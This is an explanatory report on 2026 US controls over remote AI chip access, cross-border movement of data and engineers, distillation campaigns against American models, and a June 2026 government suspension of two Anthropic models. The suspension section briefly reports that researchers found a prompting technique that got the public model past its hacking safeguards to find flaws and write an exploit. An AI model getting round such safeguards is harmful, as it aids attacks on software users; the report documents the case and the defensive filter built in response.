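An operator can't get under the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to share work as a single pool. Using a foreign intermediary doesn't help either. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for ByteDance, the capacity counts as ByteDance's.

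To show that it did not know about Chinese customers, a chip seller has to collect the checks that the data centre runs on its customers. These must cover direct and indirect ownership and control, so a Chinese company can't hide behind a subsidiary or a spin-off. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew.

### Existing operators and TikTok's feed

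The rule also covers chips already installed. When an operator starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The law firm AnJie Broad warns Chinese clients that the operator must hold the licence by February 17, 2027, not just have applied for it (AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026)). BIS will decide case by case but has not explained what it will consider. Legal 500 notes that BIS also hasn't explained what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence when the 90 days run out.

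This is a risk for anyone who financed a data centre relying on a seven-year Chinese contract. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems could reduce both the borrower's income and the value of the collateral.

One exception to the data-centre control could matter a great deal to ByteDance. An operator needs no licence if the computing power serves only commercial recommender systems (software that ranks, filters or suggests products or content) and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A cluster used only to choose videos for TikTok would probably qualify, but it would not if it also trained a chatbot. The same chips can do both jobs, so BIS will have trouble checking from Washington how a cluster is being used.

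### Licences for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers diversion more likely there. It will judge applications partly by how good the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence rules, Stan reports.

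Recipients with American headquarters don't need this licence if the supplier files monthly reports, but they are not exempt from the data-centre control. Oracle can therefore still bring chips into Johor, but it needs permission to serve ByteDance with them above the limit. The table shows how the two parts combine if ByteDance is the data centre's only Chinese customer.

| Owner and location | Licence to receive chips for other customers? | Licence to rent 1,000 H100s to ByteDance? |
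|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan | No | Yes |
| American company in the United States | No | No |

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which concerns exports. Its legal authority over new shipments is probably strong. Tan, writing before the rule, thought BIS could already restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip exports.

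BIS's legal position is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought legally years ago and wants to keep renting out. WilmerHale points out that BIS has not identified which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that against BIS. But a data-centre owner in Malaysia may not want to sue the agency that decides whether it can receive more chips.

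The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the doubt by adding remote access to the legal definition of an export. It would also let BIS fine or prosecute cloud companies that ignored the rules. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

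BIS now maintains that the 2023 words "for an entity" always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including cases where that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. On this reading, a cluster built for ByteDance alone may have been illegal from the start, while a data centre that rented ByteDance 40 percent of its capacity was legal. This reading is hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and National Law Review mocks it.

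### What the rule leaves open

The largest gap is inside the United States. The rule does not apply to chips that have never left the country, such as those in a Virginia data centre, so a Chinese company can still rent them. Tan thinks some Chinese companies probably do, although there is little public information, and warns that closing only the foreign route would encourage others to do the same.

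Cassia King argued in May 2026 that a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by more than 60 percent. Based on ChinaTalk's total for China, 60 percent would be about 1.7 million H100e. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for everything Chinese companies rented, but only about 8 percent of the 20 million H100e that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. This is how much Chinese companies could rent, not how much they are using. They would also have to work where American intelligence can most easily watch them. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this loophole as well.

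Small rentals stay legal, but AnJie Broad finds it unclear whether the limit of 12 million TPP applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. If ten start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, each is far below the limit, but together they exceed it, at 15.8 million TPP. Even if the limit applies to each customer separately, small rentals can't replace what large customers stand to lose. Splitting computing power equivalent to a million H100s into rentals below the limit would take more than 1,000 data centres, none of which could be linked to another.

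False identities are a more serious problem. A Chinese customer can rent through shell companies and hide its location with a virtual private network, and Tan notes that BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware. The rule shifts much of the enforcement work to chip sellers and cloud companies, which know their customers better than BIS does but lose money when they turn them away. Hiding should be easier for a start-up that wants 300 chips than for a company that wants 15,000 on one network for several years.

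Chinese companies can also rent chips too weak to fall under the controls, and AnJie Broad reminds its clients that not every AI chip is covered.

### China's response

On November 17 China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent at one point that day, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9 percent (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese labs and send more business to Chinese chipmakers.

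Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Beijing could have answered by restoring its controls on rare earths, but that would have wrecked the trade truce. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Chinese officials blamed the rule on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope of preventing more such rules (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

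The day after the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That was premature, since existing operators still had almost three months to get licences. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), dated December 3, still treated the rule as in force. The rule is an interim final rule, so it already applies, but BIS can revise it after public comments close in mid-January. The trade truce expires on January 10, more than five weeks before the deadline for existing operators, so the two governments could still bargain over how many licences BIS grants.

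## How do data and skilled staff cross a closed border?

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia still has to get its training data there, and it needs engineers who can use the chips and data to build a model. Data is much easier to move than people. A developer can keep one copy in Shenzhen and send another to Johor over a network, which avoids customs inspection. The main obstacles are legal, and they come from both governments.

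### Rules on sending data abroad

China's controls on sending data abroad are based on three laws: the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and two 2021 laws on data security and personal information. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, which broadly means data that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. It also needs one to send personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information, such as medical records, on 10,000. Smaller transfers usually need a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest need neither.

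These rules hardly affect public web text. They matter more to a lab that wants to train on its own users' conversations, which are some of its most useful data. The lab can remove everything that identifies a person, since Chinese law does not treat truly anonymous data as personal, but that takes work and may make the data less useful.

The American rule restricts data going the other way, to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It took effect in April 2025, and full enforcement began on July 9, according to Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”*. The Justice Department's fact sheet says the rule applies to deals involving data on more than 100 Americans for human genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric data, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 100,000 for identifiers such as social security numbers. Unlike the Chinese rules,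 it counts anonymized and encrypted data.

Americans may not sell such data to buyers in the six countries. If they sell it to other foreign buyers, the contract must forbid resale to those countries. They may hire staff or contractors there who would have access to the data, but only with government-approved security measures. An American hospital group that wanted an engineer in Shanghai to work on its patient records would therefore have to keep the engineer from seeing most of them.

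The rule exempts data that is already lawfully public, including data in open repositories. It could slow a Chinese company that makes medical or genetic AI, but it has very little effect on one that trains chatbots.

### Hard drives to Malaysia

Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers and later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the parameters of a new model.

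The company chose suitcases because it thought sending so much data over the internet could take months. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, 80 terabytes would take about seven and a half days. Tom's Hardware instead took the story to mean 80 terabytes on each of the 60 drives, or 4.8 petabytes in total. The table gives the time for both volumes, assuming the link runs at full speed throughout.

| Volume | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 10 gigabits a second |
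|---|---|---|---|
| 80 terabytes | 74 days | 7.4 days | 18 hours |
| 4.8 petabytes | 12 years | 15 months | 44 days |

The smaller volume is almost certainly right, because the largest ordinary hard drives in 2025 held about 36 terabytes. Sending that much data would take "months" only over a slow connection. A large company can buy a faster one, but international links out of China are expensive and run through state-owned carriers, and a week of heavy traffic to a Malaysian data centre is easy to notice. Tom's Hardware lists avoiding attention as one reason for the flight. The engineers seem to have carried the results home too, although five hundred gigabytes would cross a one-gigabit link in little more than an hour, which also suggests that they wanted to avoid attention.

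Flying data on hard drives also takes time, because the data has to be copied. A hard drive typically runs at 200 megabytes a second, so copying 80 terabytes takes under two hours if all 60 drives run at once, but almost five days if they run one after another.

Preparation was the greater burden. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program because they knew large changes would be hard to make once the drives had left. A team with the chips on site could have started sooner and fixed its mistakes as it went.

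The company also had to hide its identity. It had rented from the same data centre in 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors tightened their audits, the data centre asked the company to use a Malaysian firm instead, so it registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three local directors. Malaysia's government said in June 2025 that it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

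The US rule of November 2026 does not cover the drives, but it probably covers the server rental. Three hundred servers with eight H100s each would total 38 million TPP (total processing performance), about three times the limit for serving Chinese customers without a licence.

### Substitutes for data that is cut off

A developer that loses access to a public dataset can usually find a copy. China has blocked Hugging Face, the American site where most researchers share datasets and models, since 2023. Chinese developers use mirror sites that hold the same files, or ModelScope, a similar service from Alibaba. FineWeb, a collection of cleaned web text that Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 44 terabytes. A company could download it over a one-gigabit link in four days and keep the copy even if it later lost access to the site. A copy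 goes out of date if updates stop arriving, but most of an old copy of the web is as useful for training as a new one.

Developers can also make synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model writes. This works best when a computer can check the answers. For example, a model can attempt the same programming problem a hundred times, and the developer keeps only the programs that pass a test. It works less well for essays or legal advice, which are hard to check automatically, so the new model may learn the old one's errors. Making synthetic data also uses computing power, which Chinese labs are short of.

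Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, gets around part of that shortage. If the second model belongs to a foreign company, that company's chips produce the training examples. The method is ordinary and legal when a lab uses its own models. In January 2025, DeepSeek improved several small models with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large R1 model. But the companies that sell the leading American models mostly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

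### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had been distilling its models, according to *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic added Alibaba in a June letter to US senators, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, has the newest figures.

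| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period or date of the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Published February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Published February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Published February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
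| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's July traffic averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, nearly six times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in the February report. Some of the growth may come from better detection.

Some exchanges may also not have been used for training. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of them for training. Those requests included internal documents from a Chinese technology company and material from a Chinese police project. If Anthropic is right, the labs were sending Chinese users' data to an American company, the kind of transfer China's data rules are supposed to control.

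The US government sided with the laboratories. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China-based companies of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, although he argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 three federal agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, MeriTalk reported. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

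### The replies

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and accused Washington of using distillation as a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had already accused American developers of training on the outputs of Chinese models.

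The companies have mostly kept quiet. Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's accusation when Liu wrote, and Alibaba did not respond when the state newspaper Global Times asked about Anthropic's letter. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

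The ministry's point about common practice does not address most of the complaint, which is about false identities and broken terms of service. The complaint's critics have a better argument about how much distillation contributes to China's progress. When American officials criticized Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July, researchers in several countries replied that nobody had shown evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully account for China's progress.

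Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls. It also holds most of the evidence, such as account records and network addresses, which outsiders can't check. Still, it seems unlikely that Anthropic invented 151 million exchanges, and OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns against their own models. The traffic therefore seems fairly well established. It is unclear how much the answers improved the Chinese models, because nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without them.

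The volumes suggest that distillation can replace the expensive worked solutions used at the end of training, which a lab would otherwise pay experts to write, but not the ordinary text from which a model first learns. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, a generous guess for short answers but low for long programming tasks, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 2 percent of FineWeb. The number of exchanges is almost 200 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to improve its small models.

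Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a lab needs advanced chips to do it on a large scale. This is partly true. The lab needs chips to train on the answers from the American company's model, but the compute-intensive work of producing those answers runs on the American company's hardware, so distillation also lets a lab get more out of the chips it has.

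### The rule on "US persons"

The US government can restrict what Americans do abroad as well as what they sell. Under the export rules, a US person is an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organised under American law, or anybody in the United States. Since October 12, 2022, US persons have needed a licence to support the development or production of certain chips at certain plants in China, as EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls* explains. Gibson Dunn (2022), another law firm, lists this requirement among almost 20 changes BIS made that month. The requirement can apply even when the machines, materials and employer are all foreign.

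The rule threatened Chinese chipmakers because the toolmakers' engineers work inside the factories. A machine that deposits or etches layers a few atoms thick needs constant adjustment, and the people who know it best work for the company that built it.

Companies reacted within days, before they knew exactly what the rule covered. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese memory maker, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) reported that American toolmakers had pulled support staff from nearly every Chinese foundry they served, including SMIC and CXMT. Lam expected the new restrictions as a whole to cost it up to $2.5 billion in 2023. The Dutch company ASML told its American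 employees, including green card holders, to stop serving customers in China until further notice, according to an internal memo reported by the South China Morning Post.

Chinese companies lost staff too. Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment, told its American employees to stop research work at once, according to Fortune (2022). Semiconductor Digest described reports that many Americans, including some senior managers, had resigned from YMTC, CXMT and other companies. An engineer who wanted to stay could give up American citizenship or a green card.

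A year later, in October 2023, BIS narrowed the rule so that it mostly exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a list of allied countries. An American at ASML can therefore serve a Chinese customer again if the sale itself is legal, while an American employed by SMIC still needs a licence.

SMIC and CXMT have both expanded since 2022, so the loss of American staff did not cripple them. It probably slowed them down, but nobody can say by how much, because the limits on new equipment began in the same month. The rule also covers only Americans, but much of the world's experience in making chips belongs to engineers from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

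### Hiring from TSMC, ASML and Samsung

SMIC's most important recruit, Liang Mong Song, came from Taiwan. He worked at TSMC for 17 years, then at Samsung, and became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. Two years later SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips, and it later moved to the 7-nanometre process that Huawei now uses. Taiwan has since tried to stop others from following him. In March 2025 its investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. They accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to open an office in Taiwan and hire engineers there.

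The most ambitious case concerns ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which China cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype with a team that included former ASML engineers. Recruits received signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and some worked under false names. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. Chan, who cites the report, thinks commercial use is probably still years away.

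In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including a former Samsung executive, over the alleged leak of memory technology to CXMT. One engineer had allegedly copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before leaving Samsung. Written instructions like these cross a border as easily as any other data. Making them work takes tacit skill, which engineers gain from practice and can't fully write down, such as knowing which of a hundred settings to change when a batch goes wrong. Although CXMT had hired Korean engineers for years, most of its HBM3E memory was still unusable in late 2026.

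### How much do AI labs depend on people trained abroad?

Model developers seem to need foreign experience less than chipmakers do. In April 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution published a study tracing the careers of 201 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main technical papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often for just a year. The minority with foreign training may have mattered more than its size suggests, since a list of authors does not show who had the best ideas. But restrictions on visas or on US persons would not have affected most of the team.

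China produces many such researchers. Chan notes that up to half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek's rise therefore owed more to people who had never left China than to a large return from abroad.

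Knowledge of how to build models also spreads more easily than knowledge of how to make chips. Labs publish papers and code, and a graduate student with a few dozen chips can repeat many of the experiments. But students with so few chips can't practise a training run that uses thousands, so experience of very large runs stays scarce.

### Offices abroad

A company can also employ people where they already live. ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, has laboratories in Singapore and the United States as well as China, so a researcher in California can work for it without moving. American export controls can still apply, because under the deemed export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Chinese engineer at an American chip company in San Jose may therefore need a licence to see certain designs.

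The deemed export rule does not cover published research or general know-how, which make up most of what an AI researcher uses every day. An office abroad is also exposed to two governments, because the host can close it and the home government can object to what its staff share.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a start-up whose AI agents carry out tasks such as research and website building, tried to leave China altogether. Its parent company started there in 2022. According to Caixin Global (2026), the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in April 2025, and Manus moved to Singapore that July amid pressure from Washington. It parted with some of its Chinese staff and removed its online presence in China. Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* reported that these steps allowed it to take American investment and use models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

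The move worked well for a few months. Manus reached annual revenue of $100 million within eight months, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion.

Beijing then opened a review. In March 2026 it called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in the capital and barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report in Quartz (2026). Meanwhile, former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office. On April 27 China's planning agency prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

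Manus was a Singaporean company by then, so the legal basis matters to anyone who might copy its move. Jason Jia, a consultant at the law firm Zhong Lun, told Caixin Global that some of the company's technology, such as software that learns users' preferences, falls under China's limits on technology exports. Moving the company and sending its data abroad could each trigger those limits. On this view, the export took place when Manus left China, months before Meta made its offer.

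Manus's original investors planned to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, and the company considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By October, Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two investment firms with strong ties to China (Under30CEO's *AI Agents for Business Get a $500M Vote as Manus Goes Independent* (2026)).

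Relocation got Manus past the American restrictions but left it exposed to the Chinese ones, because Beijing still had power over its founders. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University read China's decision to block Meta's acquisition of Manus as a signal that Beijing will act to keep talent, technology, data and capital from leaking out (NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026)). *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on other founders, who had seen a move to Singapore as a way to raise foreign money and work with partners on both sides.

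China had begun to restrict travel before the Manus case. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because the officials feared that these travellers would reveal secrets or that the US would detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits keep skilled people in China, but they also cut researchers off from conferences and colleagues abroad, and they give ambitious students a reason to leave before they become important enough for the government to restrict their travel.

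### Compared with chips

A border works differently on each of these inputs.

| Input | How a developer gets more | After new supply stops | Where a government can best block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buys them or has a foundry make them | The stock keeps working but falls behind | At the factory or the seller |
| Data | Copies it at almost no cost | The copy stays complete but gets older | Before the first copy leaves |
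| Skilled staff | Hires them or trains them for years | They can train others, but they may leave | Through the person's citizenship or employer |

When a shipment of 1,000 chips is seized, the buyer loses all of them, but seized data can be copied again. If the engineers' hard drives had been seized in Kuala Lumpur, their employer would have lost some time and the price of four plane tickets, because the original data was still in China. Controls on data therefore have to stop almost every copy, and they work best on data that few people hold, such as hospital records or the private answers of a closed model.

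Skill crosses a border more slowly than data, but skilled staff can train others once they arrive. Suppose a company has 20 engineers who can run an advanced process, and each can train one more every three years. The company will have 320 after 12 years. If it hires another 20 at the start, it will reach 320 in nine years. Hiring the same 20 once it already has 160 saves only about six months. Recruiting from abroad therefore helps most at the beginning, when almost nobody at home can do the work, as with extreme ultraviolet machines. It helps Chinese AI labs much less, because they already have thousands of capable researchers and are short of chips for them to use.

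## What can a user do when an AI model or cloud account is withdrawn?

Most organisations that use AI send requests over a network to a model that another company runs. They own no AI chips and train no models themselves. If that company cuts off access, they lose the model at once and have no stockpile to draw on. Anthropic's customers lost two models this way on a Friday evening in June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

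Anthropic had released both models that Tuesday. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

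At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before giving access to two of its models to any foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and its own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

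| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | Anyone | A small group of partners |
| June 12 | Licence requirement | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | Exemption for "trusted partners" | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the requirement | Nobody yet | Approved US organisations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Customers worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

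Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

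Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Customers got back a slightly more restricted product, because the filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

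Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and most users could go back to Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until that week. But some businesses were already using Fable 5, and their tasks stopped halfway, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, a paper by two University of Surrey researchers (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Losing a model that companies had relied on for a year would do far more harm.

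Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, but the licence requirement applied to Anthropic itself, so customers of all three lost Fable 5 at the same time. A business with accounts at all three clouds therefore had no backup for the model. An account at OpenAI would have been more useful, because GPT-5.5 kept running. That protection is also limited, since OpenAI released its next model to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

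A second withdrawal might cut off only foreigners. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, which could let it keep serving Americans. The government would then probably face less pressure at home to restore access.

### Can a customer fight the order?

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the US government on June 23 and had a reasonable case. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has often sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the military-intelligence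 rule cited in the letter names specific countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

The harder legal question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. For years BIS had treated remote use of software, like remote use of chips, as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a user who collects enough answers can use them to train a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the deemed export rule exempts object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. However, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

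Commerce withdrew the controls after talks with Anthropic, a week after Legion sued. A lawsuit is a poor remedy for a cutoff that lasts weeks, and HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may do better by negotiating. Customers take no part in those negotiations. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he had used and how a developer could get a model released.

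Lutnick could impose such a requirement again. In his letter of June 26, he reserved the right to change the terms and revise the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Holland & Knight notes that in November 2026 BIS deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's published control on the weights (trained parameters) of advanced closed models. The next restriction on a model may therefore also come in a private letter.

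### Two disputes over Microsoft accounts

Users can lose ordinary cloud services in the same way. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns 49 percent. Within days, Nayara's staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that it had paid for its licences in full, that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and that Microsoft was blocking access to Nayara's data because of its own reading of European rules.

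Microsoft gave little public explanation, but said it was talking to Nayara about keeping the services going. The refiner moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services at the end of the month, and Nayara then dropped its suit. Nayara's email in India had stopped because of its suppliers' legal ties to the EU, though it had no other legal tie to the EU itself.

The other dispute began in February 2025, when the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's investigations of Israel. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the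 court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the court's "sanctioned official".

Both accounts can be true, since Khan could have lost his mailbox while everyone else at the court kept theirs. They don't establish whether Microsoft or the court cut off his access. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

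A customer who loses a model account loses little that can't be replaced, but an office account contains email, documents and often the logins for other systems. A backup model would not have helped Nayara while it couldn't reach its files. An organisation can protect itself by keeping a current copy of its data with a different provider and registering its internet domain separately. It can then direct new email to another service within a day or so, as long as its administrators can log in without the closed account.

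### What each layer of protection survives

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection: government agreements on access, models that run on domestic hardware, downloaded open-weight models, regional data centres that several countries share, and trained staff. They also want states to keep up basic security, such as installing patches, because most successful attacks still exploit old weaknesses. The table gives a rough estimate of how well these layers and a second American supplier would work under three cutoffs.

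| Protection | One supplier closes the account | Washington bars foreigners from American models | New American chips stop arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement with Washington | No help | Works if Washington keeps to it | Helps only if it covers chips |
| Second American model | Works | Fails if the order covers both | No effect at first |
| Open-weight model on a rented cloud | Works if another company owns the cloud | Works unless the cloud closes too | No effect at first |
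| Open-weight model on one's own chips | Works | Works | Works but can't expand |
| Shared regional data centre with open models | Works | Works | Works but can't expand |
| Trained staff | Make the switch faster | Make the switch faster | Get more out of old chips |

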